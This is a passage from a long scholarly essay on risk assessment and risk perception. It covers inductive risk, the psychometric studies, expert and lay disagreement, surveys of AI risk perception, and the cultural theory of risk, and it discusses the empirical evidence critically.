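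This is good advice, and it removes many of the value judgments that Rudner and Douglas describe, but it sometimes gives officials little help with a decision. A report that the yearly risk at Oxnard is between one in 10,000 and one in ten million may be accurate, but the official still has to decide whether to allow the terminal. Betz would say that officials should make that decision, since they answer to the public and scientists do not. But a scientist who wants to cover every possibility may end up reporting that the risk is between zero and one, so someone also has to decide how wide the range must be.

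Brian MacGillivray denies that the argument from inductive risk applies to risk assessors. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

A weaker version of Rudner's conclusion holds. Scientists do not have to make an ethical judgment every time they report a probability, and for a well-recorded hazard such as driving, different attitudes to error would hardly change the figure. Ethical judgments matter more when data are scarce, several models fit, and someone needs a single number. A scientist who supplies that number has struck a balance between two kinds of mistake, even if only by following the custom of the field.

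### Evidence for science and evidence for action

Hansson accepts that values should affect how much evidence people require, but he wants to keep them out of the general body of scientific knowledge, which he calls the scientific corpus. He distinguishes between deciding what belongs in a textbook and deciding what to do. Scientists collect data and, after criticism, add well-supported conclusions to the corpus. Anyone who wants to add a claim has to prove it. This strict standard keeps researchers from following false leads and makes the corpus reliable enough for people with different purposes to use.

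Officials usually take their information from the corpus of accepted scientific knowledge, but this can be dangerous when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. The evidence could be too weak for a journal to accept a paper claiming that the defect exists, yet strong enough to justify grounding the plane. Hansson therefore allows officials to act directly on data too weak for the corpus. Scientists must still judge the quality of the data just as carefully, but the amount of proof they require depends on the decision.

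Some harms would never enter the corpus through observation alone. Hansson imagines two chemicals, each of which causes cancer in five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so the five cases stand out. The other raises the number of lung cancers from 100 to 105, which looks like chance. As a rule of thumb, he says, studies of human populations can detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a chemical that causes it could therefore kill one more person in 100 without anyone noticing. The proposed thresholds for a risk small enough to ignore are usually between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Hansson calls the difference between these thresholds and what studies can detect an "ethical gap", because the absence of a detectable effect does not show that a risk is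 small enough to accept.

The two standards of evidence are hard to keep entirely apart. A toxicologist who wants to catch every possible danger should also take seriously some unproven claims about how the body breaks down chemicals. Those claims depend on others in biochemistry, which scientists accepted or rejected by the usual strict standard. Hansson admits that nobody could reassess all of these claims for each decision. The distinction also does not help the pathologist, whose tumour count goes to both the journal and the regulator.

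### Cautious assumptions

Regulators fill such gaps with default assumptions, which assessors use unless they have good evidence against them. In food safety, regulators have traditionally set the limit for people at one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals. American agencies assume that no dose of a DNA-damaging chemical is safe, and they extrapolate its risk to low doses in a straight line.

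The straight line has some scientific support, since a single particle of radiation can in principle start a cancer, and chemicals that damage DNA seem to work in a similar way. But when the evidence also allows other curves, the choice depends on who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. In the tumour example, a regulator who permits a lifetime risk of one in a million will allow a dose of 0.001 on the linear model and about 0.3 on the quadratic one. A regulator who picks the linear model to be safe has decided that restricting a harmless chemical is better than allowing a harmful one. The US National Research Council conceded in its influential 1983 guide to risk assessment, the "Redbook", that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices (quoted in Shrader-Frechette 1995, *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*).

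Cautious assumptions are easy to mistake for findings. If an assessor is cautious by a factor of ten at each of three steps, the final figure may be 1,000 times higher than the best estimate. A regulator can sensibly use that figure to set a limit, but comparing it with the death rate from car accidents would be misleading, because that rate contains no such margin. Caution about one danger can also increase another. For example, a town that stops chlorinating its drinking water because it overestimates the cancers chlorine causes may bring back typhoid.

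Defaults can also favour the project under review. When the Department of Energy evaluated Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a nuclear waste site in 1992, it told its scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable. According to Shrader-Frechette, they could not answer that they did not know, and had to call the site suitable if they could not prove otherwise. The peer reviewers unanimously warned that standard statistics could not measure the uncertainty about future earthquakes and volcanoes. Under the department's rule, the less the scientists knew about these dangers, the more likely they were to find the site suitable.

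## What people weigh when they judge a danger

The expected-value formula counts a death on a ski slope the same as a death from a food preservative, although the skier chose the danger and the eater probably did not know about it. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to measure how much such differences matter to people, first by studying what people do and later by asking them. Their results bear on whether the public and professional assessors disagree so often because one side has its facts wrong or because the two care about different things.

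### Inferring values from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger people will accept. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so he could infer what people find acceptable from figures on deaths and benefits. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he concluded from data on common industries and activities that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept roughly eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

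By Starr's reasoning, a regulator could set a limit for a preservative by dividing the death rate of an equally beneficial sport by 1,000. But behaviour reveals what people value only if they know the risks and have real alternatives. A man who takes a job in a mine may have had no other offer, and people who ate a preservative for years without hearing that it was dangerous had not accepted that danger. Starr's method also assumes that society has approved whatever level of risk an industry happens to have reached, even when the question is whether that level is too high.

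The factor of 1,000 is also hard to interpret, because skiing and food preservatives differ in more than voluntariness. A skier can see the slope and slow down, and usually knows at once if something has gone wrong. Death rates alone cannot show which of these differences makes people more tolerant of the risk.

### Rating thirty hazards

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they put the question to people directly. Their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, founded the psychometric paradigm, a line of survey research that explains judgments of danger by the qualities people see in hazards. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, using the same hazards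 and nearly the same wording.

The list had 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to skiing and food colouring. Some participants ranked them by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales. These are the average ratings of three hazards in 2013:

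| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Kills one at a time to many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
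| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

Nuclear power had an average risk score of 64, against 56 for smoking and 50 for motor vehicles, although smoking and driving both kill far more Americans.

The nine scales overlap. In 2013, for example, people thought they had less control over hazards that seemed more involuntary. To account for such overlap, the psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces many overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, and in 1978 they found two factors. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if it can kill many people at once, usually kills when something goes wrong, and frightens people at a gut level. It scores high on "unknown risk" if it is new, involuntary, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. The boundary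 between the factors has since moved. Later studies counted lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits as part of dread, and in 2013 voluntariness also contributed more to dread.

Dread was the more important of the two. Slovic and his colleagues found that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

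The 1978 answers counted against Starr's idea of an optimum, since participants called the risk too high in half of their judgments. They tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, but the correlation was weak, at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) In 2013 the correlation between tolerated risk and benefit had disappeared.

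The ranking of the hazards hardly changed in 35 years. The rank correlation between the two studies was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, even though the participants were very different. But Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce the 1978 finding that people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they considered largest. People can evidently consider a danger large without considering it unacceptable. In 2013, handguns had the highest risk score, 77, yet the participants on average wanted that risk to fall by 10% at most. Those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles, which scored only 50, to be about eight times safer.

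The two factors also depend on the method, because people can only rate the qualities a researcher asks about. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were, participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although homicide had a very different profile on the rating scales. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of danger.

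### Experts and annual deaths

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the same team compared people's risk scores with technical estimates of annual deaths for the 25 hazards that had such estimates. The correlation was 0.92 for professional risk assessors, 0.62 for the League of Women Voters and 0.50 for a group of students. The psychologists concluded that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths, and that laypeople seemed to mean something more by the word.

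When the psychologists asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, the answers were fairly close to the technical figures. But laypeople's risk scores differed from their own death estimates as well as from the experts' scores, and were higher for hazards that might cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Someone who had only overestimated the deaths from nuclear power would not show this pattern.

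Laypeople may still have been weighing only deaths. The instructions that Fox-Glassman and Weber copied from the original asked participants to consider "the risk of dying". A person who thinks that reactors kill almost nobody in an average year, but that one might eventually kill 100,000 people, can report few annual deaths and a high risk based only on lives lost. That person is closer to the expected-value formula than an expert who looks only at an ordinary year. Whether the high score is reasonable then depends on the probability of the disaster, which is a hard factual question.

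The contrast between experts and laypeople is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had tested it and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and later ones did not separate the effect of expertise from that of social and demographic differences, which also correlate with people's views of risk. If most of the experts in a study are men and half of the laypeople are women, for instance, a gap between the groups may have little to do with training. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, add that only one earlier study had checked which group better estimated the size of risks. The experts did better, but there were only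 15 of them, from a mixture of fields.

Experts also disagree among themselves. In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Ann Bostrom cites a survey in which life scientists considered nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists considered them riskier than scientists who worked as business consultants did. She also describes a study in which Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues concluded that the probability of death is a primary influence on laypeople's intuitive risk judgments too, although the potential for catastrophe also affects those judgments.

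The early studies analysed the average rating of each hazard, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that this made dread and unfamiliarity seem to explain much more of people's judgments than they do. Suppose that dread accounts for a quarter of the variation in each person's risk ratings, and that the rest comes from random personal quirks. In the average of 75 people's ratings, the quirks nearly cancel out, and dread accounts for about 96% of the variation. A researcher could then predict very well how Americans on average will rank a new technology, but not what any one American thinks of it. Slovic and his colleagues recognised this problem and began studying whether their results held for individuals.

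These objections weaken the claim that experts judge risk by counting deaths while the public judges it by dread. They don't undermine the more limited finding that, when people score hazards for "risk", qualities other than the annual number of deaths help predict the average score.

### The case that the public is mistaken

In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency compared its own experts' views of environmental health risks with the public's. Radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites were among the public's top five concerns, but the experts rated none of them high. The experts gave high ratings to indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, which the public ranked last. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's views.

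In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) uses this case to distinguish technocrats, who want regulators to follow the scientific evidence, from populists, who want them to follow the citizens. Slovic leans towards the populists and thinks laypeople have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect. Sunstein replies that Slovic's own experiments support the technocrats, because they show how often people get the facts wrong.

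His main evidence is a set of experiments on causes of death by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one, the psychologists told people that car accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. They also overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. Many wrongly believed that homicide kills more people than suicide.

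Sunstein attributes many of these errors to the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can think of an example. This is often sensible, but it makes people overestimate the likelihood of whatever the news covers. It also makes people who live on flood plains much less likely to buy insurance if there has not been a flood recently, although the danger may be the same.

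Sunstein is right that a person who fears a hazard because they overestimate how many people it kills has made a factual mistake, not discovered a value that the experts overlooked. Dread might sometimes result from the same mistake, since people may well dread whatever they believe kills many others. But a person can be wrong about the number of deaths and also care about consent or catastrophe. Finding many mistakes therefore does not show how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone knew the death figures. To estimate that, a researcher needs to ask people about deaths, values and policy separately.

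### One hundred risks in pairs

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. These included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with possible catastrophes such as nuclear war and asteroid collisions. Respondents compared two risks at a time. Each respondent made 60 comparisons, 15 on each of four questions drawn at random from a set of nine. The questions included which risk killed more Americans in the previous year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, and which it should spend more money on. A risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

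The scores for deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual numbers on a logarithmic scale. But respondents often gave priority to risks that they did not think were very deadly, as these rankings out of 100 show:

| | Spending priority | Perceived deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Heart disease | 2 | 3 | 17 | 36 |
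| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 |
| Child abuse | 4 | 29 | 1 | 14 |
| Contaminated drinking water | 5 | 61 | 4 | 3 |
| Smoking | 45 | 1 | 72 | 35 |
| Car accidents | 48 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 49 | 94 | 29 | 9 |

Friedman then used a regression to estimate how strongly each judgment was associated with spending priority when the others stayed the same. The coefficient was 0.41 for unfairness, 0.34 for government responsibility and only 0.11 for the harm a risk caused, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). A risk that won 10 percentage points more of its comparisons on unfairness won about 4 points more on priority, compared with about 1 point for the same lead on harm. Harm alone accounted for 33% of the variation in priorities, while unfairness and responsibility together accounted for 83%.

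Friedman found the same pattern in all fifteen subgroups he tested, defined by traits such as party, education, race and gender. He concluded that Americans' priorities depend more on their values than on their understanding of the facts. This contradicts Sunstein's explanation of why public spending does not match the death statistics.

However, the respondents knew less than one might infer from the correlation of 0.82. They answered 72% of the comparisons of deaths correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They still ranked homicide (9th) above suicide (13th), the same mistake people made in the 1970s. They ranked opioid overdoses 6th and falls 37th, although by Friedman's figures opioids kill about 35,000 people a year and falls 33,000. They ranked terrorism 51st, although it kills about as many Americans as lightning does and so belongs below the 69 risks that kill at least 1,000.

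Pairwise comparisons also cannot show whether people overestimate a number. Someone who thinks that terrorism kills 10,000 Americans a year and cancer kills 600,000 ranks the two correctly but greatly overestimates deaths from terrorism. Lichtenstein's finding that people exaggerate rare causes of death is therefore compatible with Friedman's finding that they rank causes fairly well. Friedman answers that even 10,000 deaths would be few compared with diabetes or air pollution, so a mistake of that size could not explain why terrorism came third in priority. This argument is persuasive for terrorism but less so for two risks that kill similar numbers, such as opioids and falls, where a mistake about deaths could change the order.

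The figures for values also need caution. As with the psychometric studies, most of the analysis uses averages over many respondents, although Friedman got similar results when he allowed for differences in perception between groups. His data are correlations, so people may have called a risk unfair because they already wanted the government to spend money on it. "The government has more responsibility to reduce this" is also close in meaning to "the government should spend more on this", so responsibility would predict support for spending well without explaining much. Friedman points out that respondents did distinguish the two, ranking nuclear war first for responsibility but 21st for spending.

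Spending priority also depends on what money can achieve. A respondent might rank smoking 45th because they think smokers have only themselves to blame, or because they think another billion dollars would not persuade many to stop. Friedman acknowledges that his survey cannot separate opinions about cost-effectiveness from the priorities themselves.

When Friedman asked which risks did more "harm", the answers correlated at 0.94 with the answers about deaths. These laypeople judged harm much as the experts in *Rating the Risks* had judged risk. They considered fairness and responsibility when asked what the government should do. This supports the defenders of objective risk on one point, because it suggests that ordinary people can estimate a danger's size separately from its importance. It also suggests that the word used in the question matters. "Risk" can mean either size or importance,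 so a survey that asks only how risky something is cannot show which one a high score reflects.

### Experts and the public on AI

Friedman's respondents, who answered before ChatGPT existed, ranked artificial intelligence 96th for deaths and 88th for spending. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, have since used the psychometric approach to compare 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be like within ten years, such as "independently drives automobiles" or "divides society". Each participant rated 15 of them at random. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with these averages:

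| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the development is | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to oneself | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value, from negative to positive | −4 | −20 |

The experts expected more from AI than the public did and saw more benefit and less risk in it, but even they rated the developments as slightly negative on average. The two groups also seemed to weigh risks and benefits differently. In a regression predicting overall value, benefit had about three times as much influence as risk among the experts (coefficients of 0.62 and −0.20) and about twice as much among the public (0.70 and −0.36). If the groups do weigh them differently, an expert and a layperson who agreed about a system's risks and benefits might still disagree about whether it was good.

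The experts rated some topics as riskier than the public did. They rated the risk of AI that "knows everything about me" at 74, compared with the public's 61, and the risk of AI that divides society at 58, compared with 47. Driverless cars had one of the largest gaps in the other direction, with the experts rating the risk at −11 and the public at 36.

Rowe and Wright's objection applies here. The experts were 78% men, with a median age of 36.5, while the public group was 48% men, with a median age of 51. Brauner and his colleagues found the experts through their own networks and by emailing researchers, and 11 of the experts claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts judged each statement. Brauner's team describes the differences between the groups as generally small.

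Participants may also have meant different things by "risk". Both groups gave a lower risk to AI that "destroys humanity" (31 from the experts and 42 from the public) than to AI that knows everything about them. They almost certainly did not think extinction would be less bad than a loss of privacy. They may have lowered the score because they considered extinction unlikely, especially the experts, who rated its likelihood at −76. If so, they combined probability and severity in their heads, roughly as a risk assessor does formally. Other participants may have rated how bad each development would be if it happened. The averages would then mix both kinds of answer, and there is no record of actual deaths to check them against.

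Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make experts less sensitive to its risks, and that the public may know too little or have seen too much negative coverage. Their data fit these explanations, but also the possibility that people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to work in the field.

### Whether a quality ought to count

Even if better surveys proved that nearly everyone minds an involuntary danger more than a voluntary one, an assessor would still need a reason to give involuntary deaths extra weight. The need for consent is such a reason, whatever surveys find, but other things people weigh have no such support. Friedman observes that Americans felt much less sympathy for the victims of crack cocaine in the 1980s than for the victims of opioids today. A regulator who copied the public's weights exactly would have copied that difference.

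The way experts rate hazards does not settle the matter either. The correlation of 0.92 shows that the scores a small group of risk assessors gave to hazards closely followed annual deaths. The assessors may have scored this way because they were trained to, or because deaths were what they could measure. The correlation does not show that they considered catastrophe and consent and found good reasons to ignore them. An expert on reactors knows more than most people about how often pumps fail, but has no comparable advantage in judging whether it is worse for a thousand people to die together than separately.

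Each quality on the psychologists' list therefore needs its own argument for why it should count. Newness, for example, is probably not bad in itself. If people worry about a new technology because its safety record is short, the right response is to use a wider range of probabilities, not to give its victims more weight. Surveys can't settle whether worry counts as a harm or whether deaths are worse when they happen together, because these are moral questions.

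Surveys can still help show what a particular dispute is about. If residents oppose a chemical plant because they think it will kill a hundred people a year, evidence that it will kill almost nobody should change their minds. If they already believe that but object because they weren't consulted, the same evidence doesn't address their objection. Sunstein accepts that science alone cannot determine the right policy, so his disagreement with the populists is partly about how often the first kind of dispute occurs.

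An official may also follow the public's values, even while thinking them mistaken, because the money being spent is the public's. This democratic argument is stronger for preferences that people keep after learning the facts than for answers they gave in a few seconds online. It also leaves open how an assessor should put those preferences into a formula. In the 2013 ratings, people felt less control over hazards they dreaded and over hazards they had not chosen, so an assessor who added separate penalties for dread, involuntariness and lack of control could easily count the same objection three times.

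## Whether social worldviews decide which dangers are feared

Psychometric surveys help explain why Americans on average fear nuclear power more than cars, but not why one American fears nuclear power and her neighbour does not. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered an explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that no society can worry about every danger, so people select some and ignore others, and the selection defends a way of life. Scholars call this the cultural theory of risk.

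If social worldviews decide which dangers people fear, a dispute over a pesticide is partly a dispute over how people should live, and better toxicology may not end it. The evidence for this theory is mixed, and even strong evidence would not show that all judgments about risk are equally good.

### Group and grid

Belief in a danger can help people enforce their rules. In a passage of Deuteronomy that Douglas discussed in earlier work, God threatens those who disobey his commandments with fever, blight and mildew. Anyone who believes this has a reason to stop a neighbour from disobeying. The law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, suggests that New Yorkers with a similar outlook today might well blame floods and fires on corporate industry and excessive consumption, rather than on impiety.

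Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on a collective rather than competing and fending for themselves. "Grid" is how much a person's role depends on categories such as sex, age or family. It ranges from ways of life in which rank determines who holds which office to those in which anyone may take any role. The two dimensions give four worldviews, each with its own predicted fears.

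| Worldview | Group | Grid | Predicted attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Weak | Low | Dismisses environmental dangers, since accepting them would lead to limits on business |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | Stresses pollution and technology, since industry seems a source of injustice |
| Hierarchy | Strong | High | Stresses disorder and deviance, but dismisses environmental warnings as attacks on those in charge |
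| Fatalism | Weak | High | Sees little point in trying to reduce any danger |

Cultural theorists disagree about the details. Kahan doubts that fatalism is a way of life, and he puts someone like the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements where others put the fatalist. Such a man resents government interference but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their places. He may not worry about global warming but still believe that sexual deviance will bring calamity.

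### Testing the theory with questionnaires

Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, ran the first statistical tests around 1990, using two surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland that were designed for other purposes. Respondents scored higher on individualism if they agreed that "the most able rise to the top" in America, on hierarchy if they agreed with "I'm for my country, right or wrong", and on egalitarianism if they wanted a "fairness revolution".

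Dake and Wildavsky reported promising correlations between these scores and people's concerns about society. But Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, notes that Dake left out several hazards that did not correlate significantly with the worldviews. In later studies, mostly European, worldviews explained only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk, and only 7% after correcting for the unreliability of the scales. At 5%, a researcher using worldviews to guess whether someone was more or less worried than the typical respondent would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

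A French survey gave a similar result. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, analysed interviews with a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 risks, and found that worldviews explained at most 6% of the variation. The questionnaire also had problems. Someone who disagrees that France has gone too far in pushing equal rights should be an egalitarian, but answers to that statement hardly correlated with answers to three of the other four egalitarian statements. Scores for hierarchy and individualism correlated at 0.49, although the theory treats the two as rival ways of life. Brenot and colleagues reasonably point out that a bad questionnaire does not refute the theory, though it does not support it either.

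Dake's scales might have failed in Europe because they were too American. To test this, Sjöberg gave the original version to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, and found correlations close to Dake's. For example, egalitarianism had a correlation of 0.36 with worry about the dangers of technology, which corresponds to 13% of the variation in that worry. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

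One of the strongest correlations, 0.59, was between egalitarianism and concern about racial injustice. This is to be expected, because one of the eight statements on Dake's egalitarian scale is that racial injustice is a very serious problem. Two more statements also repeat items from the list of concerns. This overlap makes the scale look like a better predictor of those concerns than it is.

Sjöberg's results also leave it unclear whether the theory explains anything that ordinary political ideology does not. He compared how the scales correlated with different concerns, and the patterns for hierarchy and individualism were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.96. An ordinary liberal-to-conservative scale gave nearly the same pattern in reverse. According to the theory, hierarchists and individualists should both dismiss pollution but disagree about other dangers. In Fresno they worried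 about the same things, so one political dimension described the answers about as well as two cultural ones.

### Cultural cognition

Kahan and his colleagues tried to save the theory by measuring worldviews differently. On Dake's separate scales, a person can score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory then makes no clear prediction about what that person fears. Kahan's team instead gave each person a single position on a scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism and another on a scale from individualism to communitarianism. In American samples, the answers within each scale are more consistent with one another than the French answers were.

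Douglas and Wildavsky held that people believe in certain dangers because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists object that a way of life has no aims and cannot cause anyone to believe anything. Kahan instead looks for the cause in individual psychology. He argues that people form beliefs that protect their identity as members of a group, and that they do so through the same mental processes that psychometric researchers study. He calls this tendency cultural cognition.

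A survey does not make it obvious whether worldviews shape fears or fears shape worldviews. Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, argues that an egalitarian may easily come to see industry as dangerous, whereas fear of nuclear power would hardly make someone want to raise more sensitive boys. He admits relying mainly on psychological theory, though he also cites a statistical analysis that favours his view. A third factor, such as loyalty to a political party, could still produce both the worldview and the fear.

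The new scales do not entirely avoid the problem of overlap. Several individualist statements say that the government interferes too much or should not protect people from themselves. Disputes about guns and pollution are largely about whether the government should interfere, so a respondent who opposes regulation in general may say guns are safe as another way of opposing gun laws.

Mary Douglas thought the scales had an American feel, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly in translation. He does not consider this a problem, because a Swede can believe in hierarchy without complaining about "welfare cheats". Researchers have since written British statements and tested them on a representative sample of 1,500 people. According to *Development and Validation of Novel Scales to Measure Cultural Worldviews*, the initial results fit the patterns cultural theory predicts. But if every country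 needs its own questionnaire, researchers have to settle the statements before they look at data on what people fear. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the statements until the results supported the theory.

### Better reasoning and wider disagreement

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), the text of a talk, Kahan reports several surveys in which people who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning were the most divided along cultural lines about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. People who scored highest on scientific literacy were also the most divided about climate change. These results are evidence against the idea that people disagree about danger because they think hastily, since careful reasoners should then agree more with one another and with the experts.

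An average can conceal disagreement between people with different worldviews. Suppose that among people who know little science, 60% of egalitarians and 50% of individualists consider climate change a serious danger, while among those who know a lot, the figures are 80% and 30%. If the two groups are the same size, 55% of people are worried at both levels of knowledge. A researcher who looked only at this average would conclude that scientific knowledge makes no difference, although the gap between the groups is 10 points among those who know little and 50 among those who know a lot.

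Kahan thinks people use whatever ability they have to defend their group's beliefs, so the most able people defend them best. The surveys alone cannot establish this, because people who know more science may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their side is supposed to think. Two careful people may also come to disagree because they trust different newspapers, without either reasoning badly. Kahan's team ran experiments to rule out such alternatives.

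On either interpretation, the finding gives reason to doubt that science lessons will settle a political dispute about danger. The dispute can still have a correct answer, because how much the climate warms, for example, doesn't depend on whether knowledgeable people agree about it.

### Errors to correct or values to respect

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein explained public fears mainly by mental shortcuts. He recommended giving more power over regulation to experts who would use cost-benefit analysis and be largely shielded from pressure by politicians. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of the book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that Sunstein had left out culture.

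They objected that Sunstein had misdescribed the conflict. If fears came only from mental shortcuts that everyone shares, the public should be on one side and the experts on the other. But in disputes about guns, nuclear power or the HPV vaccine, the public itself is divided. They also objected to his remedy. Experts may know more about how many people guns kill, but they have no special competence to decide whether the law should express an egalitarian or a hierarchical vision of society.

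In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and some of the beliefs are false. He wrote that officials should not neglect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing fears that express a worldview.

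The later surveys of careful reasoners count against Sunstein if he meant that cultural disagreement comes from quick, intuitive thinking, but they do not affect his main point. A false belief about how many people a vaccine harms is still false when a capable person defends it at length, and a government that acts on it may let people die of a preventable cancer.

Kahan's side is stronger where something other than beliefs about danger motivates people. He thinks many egalitarians want strict gun laws more because they hate what guns stand for than because they are sure the laws would save lives. If so, the legislature has to openly judge their objection to what guns stand for as a claim about how people should live.

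Kahan saw that this is a problem for his own position. A liberal state is not supposed to impose one group's vision of the good life on everyone else, so following the public's fears may sometimes be unjust. For example, hierarchists who want to regulate promiscuous sex as a danger to health may mainly want to mark some people as deviant. He therefore suggested, half seriously, that the best defence of Sunstein's cost-benefit analysis might be that its dull language keeps such conflicts out of the law, though he was not sure he accepted this defence.

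The defence would work only as long as nobody examined the calculations closely. An analyst who counts a death as 6,000 lost working days has made a choice that people can contest, and those who lose a dispute have reason to look for it. Sunstein is right to separate values from errors of fact, but this does not justify leaving the whole decision to experts, because cost-benefit analysis contains both.

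### Americans' worries about AI

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, present their results as evidence for cultural theory. They analysed 5,255 American adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about dangers such as biased decisions, impersonation and job losses. Three more asked about trust in AI, its regulation, and whether the respondent was more excited or concerned.

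The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They chose four groups, named them, and then compared the groups' opinions about driving, which they had not used to sort people.

| Group | Share of adults | Phone use while driving | Aggressive driving | AI or human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.42 |
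| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | 1.20 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | 1.45 | 1.55 | 2.32 |

In the two middle columns, 1 means a major local problem and 3 means no problem. In the last column, 1 means that AI drives much better than people and 4 means that people drive much better. The two groups most worried about AI also viewed all six driving hazards in the survey as more serious. Rafe and colleagues say that cultural theory predicts this, since a worldview should shape a person's fears about many hazards at once.

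But the survey did not measure group, grid or any other worldview, so it could not show that worldviews caused the pattern. The pattern also differs from the one the theory predicts. Douglas and Wildavsky expected each way of life to stress some dangers and dismiss others, but in this survey the people who worried more about AI worried more about everything. Either a generally anxious temperament or a habit of choosing the strongest answer on any questionnaire would produce that result.

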